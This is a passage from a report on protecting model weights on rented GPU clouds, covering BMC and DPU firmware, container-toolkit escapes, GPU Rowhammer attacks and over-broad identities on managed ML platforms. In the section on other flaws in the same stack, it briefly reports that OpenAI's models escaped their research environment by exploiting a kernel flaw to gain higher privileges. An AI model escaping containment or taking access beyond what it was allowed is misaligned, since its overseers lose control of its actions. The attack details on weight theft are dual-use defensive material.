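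Attackers have used BMCs in practice, though the known cases don't involve AI models. Moore lists ransomware that got in through BMCs in 2018, and iLOBleed, which could wipe the host's disks on command. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the first BMC flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The flaw affected AMI's firmware, which Eclypsium believes is common in AI data centres.

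### When the DPU trusts the tenant

DPUs can keep tenants apart only if the host can't change them. Whether it can depends on how the provider sets them up.

NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, the documentation for its BlueField DPUs, describes their default setting as "host-trusted". In this mode, the host's administrator can load network drivers, update the card's firmware and change how the card operates, including by switching it to a mode in which its own processor does nothing and it works as an ordinary network card. This default suits a company that runs its own servers, but on a rented bare-metal server the administrator is the tenant, whom the DPU is supposed to contain.

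Zero-trust mode removes this power. The host can no longer manage the card, and only the data centre's administrator can, either from the DPU's own operating system or through its management controller. NVIDIA lists five things that this mode can block:

- taking ownership of the network port
- reading the hardware counters
- using the card's tracing function
- using RShim, a direct link from the host to the DPU's processor
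- installing firmware from the host

A provider can apply these restrictions individually, so a customer who is told that a cluster uses zero-trust mode should ask which of the five are in force. A tenant can't enable the mode if the provider forgot to, because the host can't turn it on or off.

Nanos and colleagues looked for RShim from inside rented machines during their tests of GPU clouds. After checking only a handful of providers, they had found at least one host where the link was open, which gave the tenant a route to the DPU. One case is too little evidence to judge how common the mistake is. They also point out that reinstalling the host doesn't reflash the DPU, which is a second computer inside the server and passes to the next tenant with it. They therefore recommend that providers also reinstall the DPU's software and firmware when they recycle servers between tenants.

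The setting isn't new or hard to find. NVIDIA's manual page for *mlxprivhost*, the tool that restricts the host, describes the tool as meant for hosts that "cannot be considered 'trusted'". NVIDIA supplies the setting, and the provider is responsible for using it.

Lambda, a neocloud, says that on its new bare-metal service it runs the DPU in zero-trust mode and operates the BMC itself. It is introducing the service on clusters reserved for one customer, where there is no other tenant to attack, but these restrictions would still help protect whoever rents the machines next.

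Zero-trust mode protects the DPU from the tenant, but the tenant is still exposed to anyone who controls the DPU. Lambda's DPU supplies the server's boot disk and manages its storage volumes, so an attacker who controlled it could interfere with both. A lab can limit this risk by encrypting its data before it leaves the host.

### Who can apply each remedy

Most of the remedies in the table are available only to the provider. The last two are the main ones a tenant can apply, though attestation depends on the provider's help. Attestation requires a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that records and signs measurements of the software a server starts.

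| Remedy | Who can apply it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reflashing all firmware between tenants | Provider | Known flaws in the fresh firmware; any device the process skips |
| Hardware that blocks or checks firmware changes | Manufacturer builds it; provider chooses it | Flaws in that hardware |
| Zero-trust mode on DPUs | Provider | Tenant still has to trust the DPU |
| Separate network for BMCs | Provider | The internal link between host and BMC |
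| Attestation of the boot firmware | Tenant, if the provider gives access to a TPM | Firmware on the BMC and add-in cards |
| Encryption of network and storage traffic | Tenant | Data in the server's memory |

Reflashing is the simplest remedy, and IBM adopted it within months of Eclypsium's report. The process must bypass the existing firmware, because an implant like iLOBleed can fake an update. Oracle avoids this problem by using a separate hardware component to wipe and reinstall the firmware. Reflashing removes an attacker's changes but doesn't fix flaws in the original firmware. If one of those flaws lets the host replace the firmware, the next tenant can do so again. Providers will have many such flaws to fix. In August 2026, runZero, Moore's company, disclosed more than a dozen in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers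 making up some of the world's most important servers*.

A hardware root of trust, such as the one in AWS's bare-metal servers, offers stronger protection because it checks the firmware before the main processor can run it. AWS and Google design their own, but smaller providers mostly have to buy what manufacturers sell. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Firmware Integrity in the Cloud Data Center* (2018) described gaps that made it hard for general-purpose servers to meet NIST's guidance on firmware that resists tampering, detects it and recovers from it. Server hardware has changed since then, so the paper is better evidence of why the problem arose than of what providers can buy now.

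Ajah and Zantedeschi, who work with firmware at Cloudflare, describe detecting a firmware compromise at very large scale as a solved problem and recovering from one as unsolved in *Automated Bare-Metal Remediation*. Cloudflare runs a large network of its own servers. A machine that fails a firmware check typically sits idle until somebody repairs it by hand. A provider under pressure to return machines to a training cluster might be tempted to relax the check.

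What customers want can also conflict with these protections. According to Lambda, some customers, including frontier labs, want direct control of firmware because they need the hardware to behave predictably. A provider that grants this control has more to clean up afterwards. If the provider refuses, the lab has to rely on the provider's choice of firmware and check it mainly through attestation.

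### Bolted: a tenant that checks its own servers

Usually, the provider checks the firmware and the tenant trusts the result. Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, built an alternative called Bolted. It lets tenants with modest security needs leave everything to the provider, while those with stricter needs can run the checks themselves and trust the provider only for physical security and availability.

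Bolted's design covers attackers before, during and after a rental, including earlier and later tenants, other customers of the cloud and a rogue administrator at the provider. It doesn't cover attacks that require physical access to the machine, so it wouldn't address Habryka's worry about a provider that ordered a theft and gave its team free access to the servers.

A server joins a tenant's cluster in several steps:

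1. The provider's isolation service takes a free server and puts it in an "airlock", a state in which it can't contact the tenant's other machines.
2. The server starts a small firmware package that clears its memory, so that nothing from the last tenant remains there. It then runs a program called an attestation agent.
3. The agent sends measurements of the firmware and other startup software, signed by the TPM, to a server that the tenant controls.
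4. The tenant's server compares the measurements with a list of approved versions. Each measurement is a hash, a short code calculated from the software, and even a one-bit change produces a different hash.
5. If everything matches, the isolation service moves the machine into the tenant's private network, and the tenant sends it the keys for encrypting disks and network traffic. If anything differs, the machine is rejected.

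In Bolted, the tenant can keep checking the software while the server is in use. Servers load everything over the network and store nothing on local disks, so the tenant needn't rely on the provider to erase a disk when the rental ends.

The approved list is useful only if the tenant has good reason to trust the firmware on it. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues therefore used open-source firmware whose source code always compiles to the same file. A tenant can read the code, build the firmware and confirm that the server runs exactly that version. An ordinary signature check confirms only who signed the firmware, which may be an old version full of known flaws.

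Under this division, the tenant has to trust the provider with very little. The isolation service, the only software the provider must run, has just over 3,000 lines of code, compared with millions in OpenStack.

The protections added moderate overhead in the researchers' tests. Preparing a server took about three minutes, and attestation added about 25% to that time. With all protections on, programs that did little reading and writing ran at almost full speed, while data-heavy programs slowed by about 30%. For some applications, the overhead was around 200%. Attestation should suit a training cluster because it happens mostly before the work starts, but encrypting all traffic between the GPUs would be harder to accept.

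Bolted also has gaps that matter for GPU servers. Manufacturers often don't let anyone replace a server's original firmware. Bolted then has to run it before loading its own, and the provider has to supply the approved measurement of the original firmware. The tenant can detect later changes to that firmware but can't inspect its original code.

The second gap is that in 2019, add-in cards such as GPUs and network cards had no standard way to prove to an outsider what firmware they were running, though work on one had begun. A tenant using the prototype could confirm that the boot firmware was the approved version but still had to trust the provider about the cards' firmware. Measuring the boot firmware also doesn't cover the BMC's separate storage, where Eclypsium made its one-bit change.

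## Container escapes, GPU drivers and who patches them in managed Kubernetes

In managed Kubernetes, the customer's containers run on the rented server's operating system and need privileged software on the host to reach the GPU. A flaw in that software can give a container control of the whole machine, including any model weights in its memory, even if the server's firmware is clean.

### How a container gets a GPU

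A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes with its own view of the files and the network. It shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on the machine, and it has no GPU unless the host provides one. With NVIDIA's GPUs, this usually takes five steps:

1. Kubernetes picks a machine with a free GPU and tells the container runtime there to start the container.
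2. The runtime unpacks the container's image, the package that holds its programs and settings.
3. The runtime calls the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the host as root, the account with full control. The toolkit connects the container to the GPU and to the driver's libraries.
4. The container's program starts and sends requests through those libraries to the NVIDIA driver, part of which runs inside the host's kernel.
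5. The driver allocates GPU memory, keeps each program's share separate and passes the work to the GPU.

The toolkit, the driver and the kernel have more privileges than the container and process input from it. The GPU can also write to parts of the host's memory, and the driver acts on what it reads there. A bug in any of these components can let a container act on the host.

An intruder with root access to the host can read the memory of every container on it and any attached checkpoint storage. On shared machines, that exposes other customers. Even if one lab rents the whole machine, an intruder who gains root through any other job the lab runs there, such as a minor one built on software from the internet, can reach the weights.

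### NVIDIAScape

At the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in May 2025, researchers from the cloud security company Wiz told NVIDIA about a flaw in its Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23266). Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains how the flaw worked.

The toolkit uses hooks, small programs that the runtime calls at fixed points while it starts a container. One of these hooks ran as root on the host but inherited its environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts, from the container image. Some environment variables can make a Linux program load extra code. The hook also used the container's files as its working directory, so the extra code could come from the image. A malicious image could therefore run its own code as root on the host before the container had started.

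The boundary between the image and the host failed, and NVIDIA was responsible for that boundary. Neither the provider nor the customer had to misconfigure anything for it to fail. NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10. It fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, which stops such variables from reaching the hook, according to Nanos and colleagues. Anyone who couldn't update immediately could turn the hook off.

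The attack arrives inside a container image, so keeping a machine off the internet doesn't prevent it. Wiz advised companies to start by patching the machines that run images from public or untrusted sources. A lab that trains only its own models may still build its images on public ones, so someone who tampers with a public image could reach the lab's hosts. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known exploitation as of 18 July 2025, according to the flaw's record in the vulnerability database GCVE. The flaw persisted after the fix was released, and Nanos and colleagues still escaped from containers at several providers in 2026.

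### Other flaws in the same stack

At least three toolkit flaws came before NVIDIAScape. CVE-2024-0132, also found by Wiz, affected version 1.16.1 and earlier. It was a race condition, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, a crafted image could exploit the flaw to gain access to the host's files. An attack using CVE-2024-0134, which GCVE (2024) recorded that November, would also start with a crafted image.

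A later vulnerability, CVE-2025-23359, affected NVIDIA Container Toolkit versions up to 1.17.3. EGI, a network of European research computing centres, gave its sites until 6 March 2025 to patch it, apply a workaround or remove the software, according to CERN's *Address vulnerabilities in nvidia-toolkit and nvidia-gpu-operator*. EGI warned that it might suspend sites that did none of these. Commercial customers rarely get such a clear deadline from their provider or set one themselves.

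The 2024 race condition didn't affect systems that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer way of describing devices to the runtime. But in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, NVIDIAScape affected only systems that used CDI, so an operator who had switched to CDI to avoid the earlier flaw could have become vulnerable to the later one.

Five more flaws from 2026 affected the toolkit and the layers around it.

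| Flaw | Component | Possible effect | Part to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-23111 | Linux kernel | Higher privileges on Google's node operating system | Kernel |
| CVE-2026-46300 ("Fragnesia") | Linux kernel | Local user becomes root on the host | Kernel |
| CVE-2026-24260 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit up to 1.19.0 | Code execution and higher privileges | Toolkit |
| CVE-2026-41567 | Docker Engine, a container runtime | Malicious container runs code as root on the host | Docker Engine |
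| CVE-2026-24187 | NVIDIA driver for Linux | Driver keeps using memory it has released | Driver |

The new toolkit flaw was another race condition, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists its severity as 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so Red Hat customers have to install the update. The driver flaw also affected the software that lets virtual machines share a GPU, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)*.

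Whether a vulnerability exposes a customer can depend on how much of the node the provider controls. Google Cloud announced in April that CVE-2026-23111 affected its Standard Kubernetes clusters, but not clusters in the default configuration of Autopilot, the mode in which Google manages the nodes.

Fragnesia may have played a part in a serious incident. When OpenAI's models escaped from their research environment in July 2026, they used a recent, publicly known kernel flaw to gain higher privileges. OpenAI didn't name the flaw, but Nanos and colleagues guess that it was Fragnesia. If so, the models exploited it about eight weeks after Google Cloud published a bulletin on it.

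### From NVIDIA's bulletin to a running node

After NVIDIA published its NVIDIAScape bulletin on 15 July 2025, the fixed toolkit could reach a node in two ways. The provider could include it in a new operating system image for the nodes, or someone could update NVIDIA's GPU Operator if the cluster used it. The operator is software that installs and updates the driver and toolkit through Kubernetes.

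Sources differ on whether GPU Operator 25.3.1 is vulnerable. Wiz lists it as vulnerable, but the GCVE record gives 25.3.0 as the last vulnerable version, and a table of NVIDIA's fixes from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, gives 25.3.1 as the fix.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft build node images for their Kubernetes services. GKE's automatic upgrades and EKS Auto Mode install new images without the customer's help, while customers with ordinary EKS node groups start the update themselves. According to NVIDIA, a customer who runs the GPU Operator on GKE first has to switch off Google's own GPU plugin and driver installation. The customer also has to keep the operator up to date.

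Microsoft put the fix into version 1.17.8-1 of the toolkit package for Azure Linux, its own Linux distribution, according to Vulners' *AZL-65648*. The fix seems to have reached running nodes, because in 2026 Azure's Kubernetes service passed Nanos and colleagues' check of the toolkit version.

Crusoe can deliver patches through a new node image or an upgrade to its GPU Operator add-on. Customers have to replace their nodes to get the new image. Crusoe handles critical upgrades to the add-on, which would presumably include a fix for a flaw rated 9.0. Customers who have taken over the add-on have to upgrade it themselves.

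The GPU driver is often handled separately. Customers who let GKE install it choose between the default version and the latest. Google Cloud says it builds these drivers in advance for each node image, which shortens start-up. In version 1.10.1 of Google Cloud's *Kubernetes Engine V1 API*, if a request leaves the driver setting blank, GKE installs no driver, so the customer must supply and maintain one.

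CoreWeave lets customers choose their GPU driver version and doesn't require them to move off a major version. It lists version 595 as supported but "not recommended due to bugs and vulnerabilities", so a lab could keep using that driver without breaking CoreWeave's rules. CoreWeave's documentation is also inconsistent about which driver a node gets if the customer doesn't choose one. CoreWeave calls version 580 the default on one page, although it also supports 615, but says elsewhere that these nodes get the latest available driver.

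Images and drivers are updated separately, so a node can have a current version of one and an old version of the other. Nanos and colleagues found this on Azure, where the toolkit was recent enough but the driver was older than their minimum version.

### Draining nodes and restarting a training run

Someone has to drain a node, by stopping its containers or moving them elsewhere, before replacing the node or its driver. GKE's automatic upgrades and EKS Auto Mode do this for the customer. Crusoe's customers start the drain themselves when they replace nodes.

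According to NVIDIA's *GPU Driver Upgrades*, the GPU Operator starts an upgrade by deleting the containers that use the GPU. If that fails, it drains the whole node, but only if the administrator has allowed it to. It then restarts the driver, tests it and makes the node available again. An administrator who protects a long training run by pausing upgrades or forbidding draining also leaves the old driver in place.

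The toolkit is the least disruptive part to patch. A new driver requires every program on the GPU to stop, and a new kernel normally requires a reboot. The NVIDIAScape fix needed neither, according to Upwind, a cloud security company. The vulnerable hook acts only when a container starts, so in principle a training job could keep running while somebody replaced the toolkit. This advantage disappears when the provider delivers the fix as a new node image.

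Suppose a lab training on 16,000 GPUs in 2,000 servers saves a checkpoint, updates every server at once and restarts an hour later. It loses 16,000 GPU-hours of computing time but almost no completed training. An unplanned stop would also lose up to 9.3 minutes of completed training if the lab saved checkpoints as often as MLCommons recommends.

Updating the servers one at a time would be much worse, because synchronous training stops whenever any server is missing, whereas a website can stay online using the remaining servers. If each replacement stalled the run for ten minutes, 2,000 replacements would stall it for almost 14 days.

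A lab could avoid pausing a run for updates by installing the new driver on spare servers and swapping them in when the run fails. Meta's run of this size failed nearly eight times a day. The run would then use a mixture of driver versions for a while, which the lab would need to test beforehand. An hour's pause matters little in a run that lasts months, so the larger obstacle is probably the fear that a new driver will make the run slower or less stable.

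### Early notice under embargo

Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has a fix. NVIDIA tells companies enrolled in its embargo programme about flaws during this period, so that they can prepare updates before attackers learn the details. Nanos and colleagues recommend that every neocloud join.

NVIDIA had the report of NVIDIAScape for 59 days before it published its bulletin, and Wiz explained the attack in full two days later. A provider with early notice could have had an update ready the day the bulletin came out, while one that learned of the flaw from the bulletin had two days to patch before Wiz's explanation. Many neoclouds patch on a fixed cycle of a month or longer, according to Nanos and colleagues.

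A provider that learns of a flaw early doesn't necessarily pass the details on to its customers. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, Google's release notes mention only "security updates" while a flaw is under embargo, and Google adds the details afterwards. This secrecy is sensible because the details would help attackers, but a lab deciding whether to interrupt a training run can't tell from the notes whether the update fixes a minor bug or a container escape.

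Embargoes may also become less useful. Nanos and colleagues argue that if a widely available AI model can find a flaw, other people have probably found it too, so sharing it only with a private list of companies gives little protection. They cite Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who thinks handling AI-found flaws in private is a waste of time. But their own count of published flaws in Kubernetes, Docker and other common software showed no clear surge from AI. For now, joining the programme is a small burden for a provider and still helps with flaws that only one team has found.

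### A virtual machine around the container

Wiz concludes from its work on several AI services that containers alone don't isolate customers from each other well enough, and recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who escapes from a container inside it gains control of that kernel but needs another flaw, usually in the hypervisor, to reach the physical host.

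At several providers, Nanos and colleagues used the NVIDIAScape flaw to escape from a container and become root on the virtual machine around it. They didn't try to go further, so the test doesn't show how strong the virtual machine's isolation was. GKE and EKS normally run their nodes as virtual machines, so Upwind expects an escape there to stay within one node.

The benefit to a lab depends on what shares the virtual machine with the attacker. If each node is one virtual machine, the barrier protects the provider and its other customers, but the lab's weights may be in the same virtual machine as the attacker. Giving each job its own virtual machine would protect the weights better. It would also let a lab run untrusted code, such as programs written by a model in training, away from the checkpoints.

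Neither Wiz nor Nanos and colleagues measured how much virtual machines reduce performance. A provider can give a virtual machine direct access to a GPU, so most of the GPU's calculations bypass the hypervisor. Virtualization mainly slows work outside the GPU, such as handling memory, storage and network traffic, and the hypervisor also uses some memory and processor time. Even small delays matter in synchronous training, because every server has to wait for the slowest one. A lab choosing between virtual machines and bare metal should time the same training job on both.

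CoreWeave's single-tenant nodes, which have no hypervisor, give up the extra barrier around each container in return for the machine's full performance.

### Attacks through the GPU's memory

A program may also be able to escape its limits without any flaw in the toolkit, through an attack on memory chips called Rowhammer. These chips store each bit as a small electrical charge in tightly packed rows. Reading some rows rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits that the attacker has no permission to change. Researchers have known of the problem in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

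One defence, error-correcting code (ECC), stores extra bits so that the memory can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Another, an input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), limits which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

In *GPUHammer* (2025), researchers at the University of Toronto produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000. They found only eight and used them to damage a model's accuracy. In *GPUBreach* (2026), Lin, Yan and colleagues from the same group used bit flips to change the tables that determine which GPU memory each program can use. Their program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, and they used it to copy a language model's weights.

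The researchers then used the GPU to become root on the host, even with the IOMMU on, because the driver didn't properly check certain data that the GPU wrote to host memory. Two other teams also took over host machines in 2026, but their attacks worked only with the IOMMU off, which is the default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

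GPUBreach worked only with ECC off, but Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out vulnerable types of GPU with ECC off by default. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on as the main defence, though on these cards it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated that defence. It aimed more of the rapid reads at the rows that cause bit flips and produced up to 377,552 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first attack. With that many, two or three flips sometimes land in the same small block, which is more than ECC can repair. ECC can miss the error if there are three flips, and although it detects two, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds afterwards, which was long enough to complete the attack.

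| Attack | GPUs with bit flips | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | Off | Not relevant | Damaged model accuracy |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | Off | On or off | Copied weights; root on the host |
| GPUThor (2026), two flips in a block | RTX A6000 | On | Off | Root on the host |
| GPUThor (2026), three flips in a block | RTX A6000 | On | On or off | Root on the host |

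GPUThor also caused bit flips on the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000 with ECC off. Those cards were in a cloud that didn't let the researchers turn ECC on, so they tried taking over the host with ECC on only on their own A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reports that the attack did this on all four cards. The attacker needs to run programs on the GPU but needs no special privileges. On the A6000 with ECC on, finding suitable memory locations took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

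All four are workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Frontier models mostly train on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and none of these experiments flipped a bit in HBM. GPUHammer tested an A100, and Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on an A30, the only HBM card in their tests. These are only two models, both from an older generation, so the results don't rule out a successful attack on HBM, but they provide no evidence that one exists.

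GPUThor argues that the A100 and later data-centre GPUs can limit a detected memory error to the program that caused it, but that their ECC is no stronger against three flips in one block. If somebody found a way to cause such flips on an A100, the rest of the attack could still work. This is a narrower claim than that in some press coverage, which suggested that the A100 might be vulnerable after all. GPUBreach's route into the host, which depends on the driver, could also still work if somebody could cause the necessary flips. Lin and colleagues confirmed that it worked on another GPU, the L4, by simulating the bit flips they couldn't cause there.

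A driver update cannot fully fix the memory itself. In a security notice summarised by OSG (2026), a US research computing network, NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors, and choosing data-centre GPUs where security matters most. The driver also uses data from the GPU without checking it, but this is a software problem that NVIDIA could fix by adding checks.

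On rented machines, the provider chooses the GPU and may also control the ECC setting. The researchers, for example, couldn't turn ECC on. A customer in that position can follow NVIDIA's advice only by asking the provider to enable ECC or by renting different hardware.

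## Flaws found in managed machine-learning platforms

A managed machine-learning platform gives each job an identity with its own permissions, so that the job's code can read training data and save its results. If that identity can read every model in the customer's storage, anyone who gets code into the job can read them too, without having to escape from its container.

### The identity a job runs under

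The three largest clouds each offer such a platform: Google's Vertex AI (now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform), Amazon's SageMaker AI and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. A training job goes through roughly the same steps on each:

1. A user asks the platform to run some code, often packaged in a container image, on a certain type of machine.
2. The platform starts a machine that the customer doesn't administer. On Vertex AI, this machine belongs to a project that Google owns, separate from the customer's. (A project is Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources and permissions.)
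3. The platform attaches an identity to the machine. Google's default identity is called a service agent, Amazon's an execution role and Microsoft's a managed identity.
4. The code gets a token, a temporary credential for that identity, from a service it can reach on the machine.
5. The code uses the token to read data from the customer's storage and to write checkpoints and the finished model back to it.

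The last two steps don't depend on who submitted the job. A user who can run code in a job therefore has their own permissions plus those of the job's identity.

Providers can limit this by checking which identities each user may use. On SageMaker, the user names an execution role in the request, and AWS uses that role to reach the storage. The user needs permission to pass the role to SageMaker, according to Elastic's *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal*.

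Vertex AI requires a similar permission to run a job under an account the customer created, according to the workflow software company Prefect. If the request names no account, the job runs under a default service agent. Google Cloud says this agent can access Cloud Storage and BigQuery, its data warehouse. A user without the permission could therefore be unable to choose an account with narrower access, yet still be able to run jobs under the broad default.

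### ModeLeak

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated two attacks on Vertex AI in 2024. *ModeLeak* describes the attacks, which the team carried out on its own test project.

The first attack required only permission to create a custom training job. The job ran as the Custom Code Service Agent, Google's default identity for customers' training code. This agent could create, read, change and delete storage buckets (named containers for files) throughout the project and access every BigQuery table, so a user's own permissions did not limit which of the project's data they could reach. If a lab had kept its checkpoints in such a project, anyone who could start a job could have copied or overwritten all of them.

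The second attack started with a malicious model, which an engineer might unknowingly download from a public repository and deploy. Unit 42 deployed one and gained control of the account that serves predictions, inside the project that Google runs for the customer. The account's permissions were read-only, but they covered every model deployed from the customer's project, including other teams' models.

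Unit 42's researchers copied all the deployed models. They also copied adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model, although Google's console had disabled exports for the fine-tuned language models. They don't report copying the base language models.

Unit 42 says Google fixed "these specific issues", but the fixes may have been narrow. In *Pickle in the Middle* (2026), Unit 42 again obtained the prediction account's credentials and could again read other deployments' files, including a complete model with its trained weights. Unit 42 doesn't explain how this was still possible. Google doesn't let customers correct the account's permissions, but they can replace it with an account of their own.

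### Flaws that providers fixed

ModeLeak stayed within one customer's resources, but the attack in *Pickle in the Middle* began outside the victim's project. The attacker needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID.

Google's Python library for Vertex AI had a flaw that let an attacker replace a customer's model during upload. When a customer uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket, the library built a name from the project ID and the region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker could create that bucket first. The library checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, then sent the model there. The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Google's service collected it. In Unit 42's test, an automated swap took 1.4 seconds. The attacker's code ran once the customer deployed the altered model.

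Google was responsible for this boundary, and the victim had made no mistake. The attack worked only on projects that didn't yet have a default bucket for that region. Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google completed the fix on 15 April. Customers then had to install the new version, because the library runs on their own machines.

Google had already fixed a similar flaw in Vertex AI Experiments. NVD's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes predictable bucket names that let an outsider steal or poison another customer's models. The entry appeared about two weeks before Unit 42 reported the upload flaw. Customers didn't have to do anything about the Experiments flaw.

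SageMaker's Python library exposed a signing key to anyone who could view a training job's details, according to *CVE-2026-1777* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Someone who could also change the job's output files might have planted code that would run the next time the job started. As with Google's library, the customer had to install the fixed version.

A third repair was entirely on the provider's side. On Azure Machine Learning, users with the Reader role could obtain the keys to the storage account that held the workspace's notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. They could use the keys to insert code into a colleague's notebook. Microsoft corrected the permissions after NetSPI, a security testing company, reported the flaw. *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes NetSPI's findings.

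### Default roles with too much access

SageMaker's quick setup used to create an execution role that could read and write every storage bucket in the customer's account. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* shows how a malicious model from Hugging Face could use that role. SageMaker ran a file that came with the model, even when the user had turned off remote code in Hugging Face's software. In Aqua Security's test, the file altered scripts used by Glue, an Amazon data-processing service, so that they would steal Glue's credentials the next time they ran.

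AWS told Aqua Security that the services were "operating as expected", but it also narrowed the default roles and emailed affected customers to say they needed to restrict their existing ones. The narrower permissions apply only to newly created policies, according to SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI*. A team that set up SageMaker before the change may still have the broad role.

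Google's Agent Engine, a Vertex AI service for running AI agents, had a similar default. Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) describes deploying an agent that revealed the credentials of its own service agent. These gave read access to every storage bucket in the customer's project and to private software images belonging to Google. Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the service uses, and advised customers to supply an account of their own that had fewer permissions. It also confirmed that the service agent couldn't alter Google's production images, a change that would have put other customers at risk.

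### A Viewer role with root access

In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) used permission to update an existing agent to reach the same Agent Engine identity. Their other finding, which concerns Ray, is a clearer example of a permission set that looks narrow. Ray is an open-source framework for spreading machine-learning work across many machines, and Google offers it as a managed service on Vertex AI.

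Suppose a lab hires a contractor to monitor its clusters and gives them the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role. Two of the role's permissions let the contractor list long-lived clusters and view their details. Neither refers to storage by name, and an administrator would probably consider both harmless.

| Permission or identity | What it appears to allow | What it allowed in the test |
|---|---|---|
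| Permission to list clusters | Seeing which clusters exist | Finding a Ray cluster |
| Permission to view a cluster | Seeing its settings | Opening a root shell on its main machine |
| Custom Code Service Agent, attached to that machine | Nothing, because the contractor was never given it | Reading and writing storage buckets and BigQuery data |

The contractor could copy or overwrite any checkpoint that the service agent could access. The token's scope didn't allow operations on accounts, so the contractor couldn't use it to take over other identities.

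Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* recommends that customers create custom roles because Google's predefined ones often include unnecessary permissions. This is good general advice, but it wouldn't have helped here, because a custom role with only these two permissions would have been enough for the attack.

The customer can instead run the cluster under a separate account, using a setting described in Google Cloud's *Class ServiceAccountSpec (1.29.0)*. If this setting is off, the cluster uses the Custom Code Service Agent. An account with fewer permissions would protect the stored checkpoints, but a contractor with a root shell could still read whatever was in the machine's memory. The customer would also have to withhold the two viewing permissions from anyone who shouldn't control the cluster.

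### Code kept in storage on Azure

Azure Machine Learning keeps the scripts for its jobs in a storage account linked to the customer's workspace. In 2025, Orca Security, a cloud security company, created a user who could read and write that storage but had no other access. The user replaced a script, and the platform ran the new version at the next scheduled job, so permission to change files also allowed the user to run code.

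The code's access depended on the machine's identity. In one test, the code read a secret from a key vault outside the workspace. In another, single sign-on was enabled by default, so the code could act as the person who had created the machine. That person was an Owner, with full control of the Azure subscription, and the researchers used those rights to make their low-privilege user an Owner too. Orca Security's data indicated that at least a third of Azure customers used the service.

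Microsoft said the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation, but it also changed the product so that jobs now run from a snapshot of their code. Altering the stored script therefore no longer affects existing or scheduled jobs. Microsoft also promised to turn single sign-on off by default in a future version.

### Disputes over "intended" behaviour

The table sorts the findings into three groups by their main cause and the provider's response. The groups can overlap, because a provider can call a default intended and still narrow it.

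| Group | Finding | What was left to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider bug | ModeLeak on Vertex AI | Checking models before deploying them |
| Provider bug | Bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments | Nothing |
| Provider bug | Bucket names in Vertex AI uploads | Updating the library |
| Provider bug | Signing key in SageMaker's library | Updating the library |
| Provider bug | Storage keys open to Azure's Reader role | Nothing further for that flaw |
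| Insecure default | SageMaker's execution role | Narrowing roles created before the change |
| Insecure default | Agent Engine's service agent | Supplying a narrower account |
| Called intended | Viewer access to Ray clusters | Restricting the role and supplying a narrower account |
| Called intended | Job scripts in Azure storage | Restricting write access and turning off single sign-on |

Microsoft has given the fullest defence of leaving such problems to customers. It treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machine that runs the scripts. It took a similar position in 2023, when Orca Security reported a related problem in another Azure service. In *Best practices regarding Azure storage keys, Azure Functions and Azure role based* (2023), Microsoft acknowledged that attackers could abuse overly broad permissions, but said that customers had granted those permissions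 and that this wasn't a security issue.

Trend Micro's *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service* explains that the service lets every user in a workspace open other users' files so that they can collaborate. According to Aqua Security, developers often choose broad roles to avoid breaking features or making users select each storage bucket. Because some broad access is intentional, a provider can't easily tell which of its customers' broad permissions are mistakes.

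Orca Security agrees that customers must protect their identities and storage, but says its attack worked in a default, supported setup. It also argues that the attack went beyond the boundary Microsoft described. Even if the workspace and its storage form a single security boundary, access to them shouldn't give someone control of the whole subscription.

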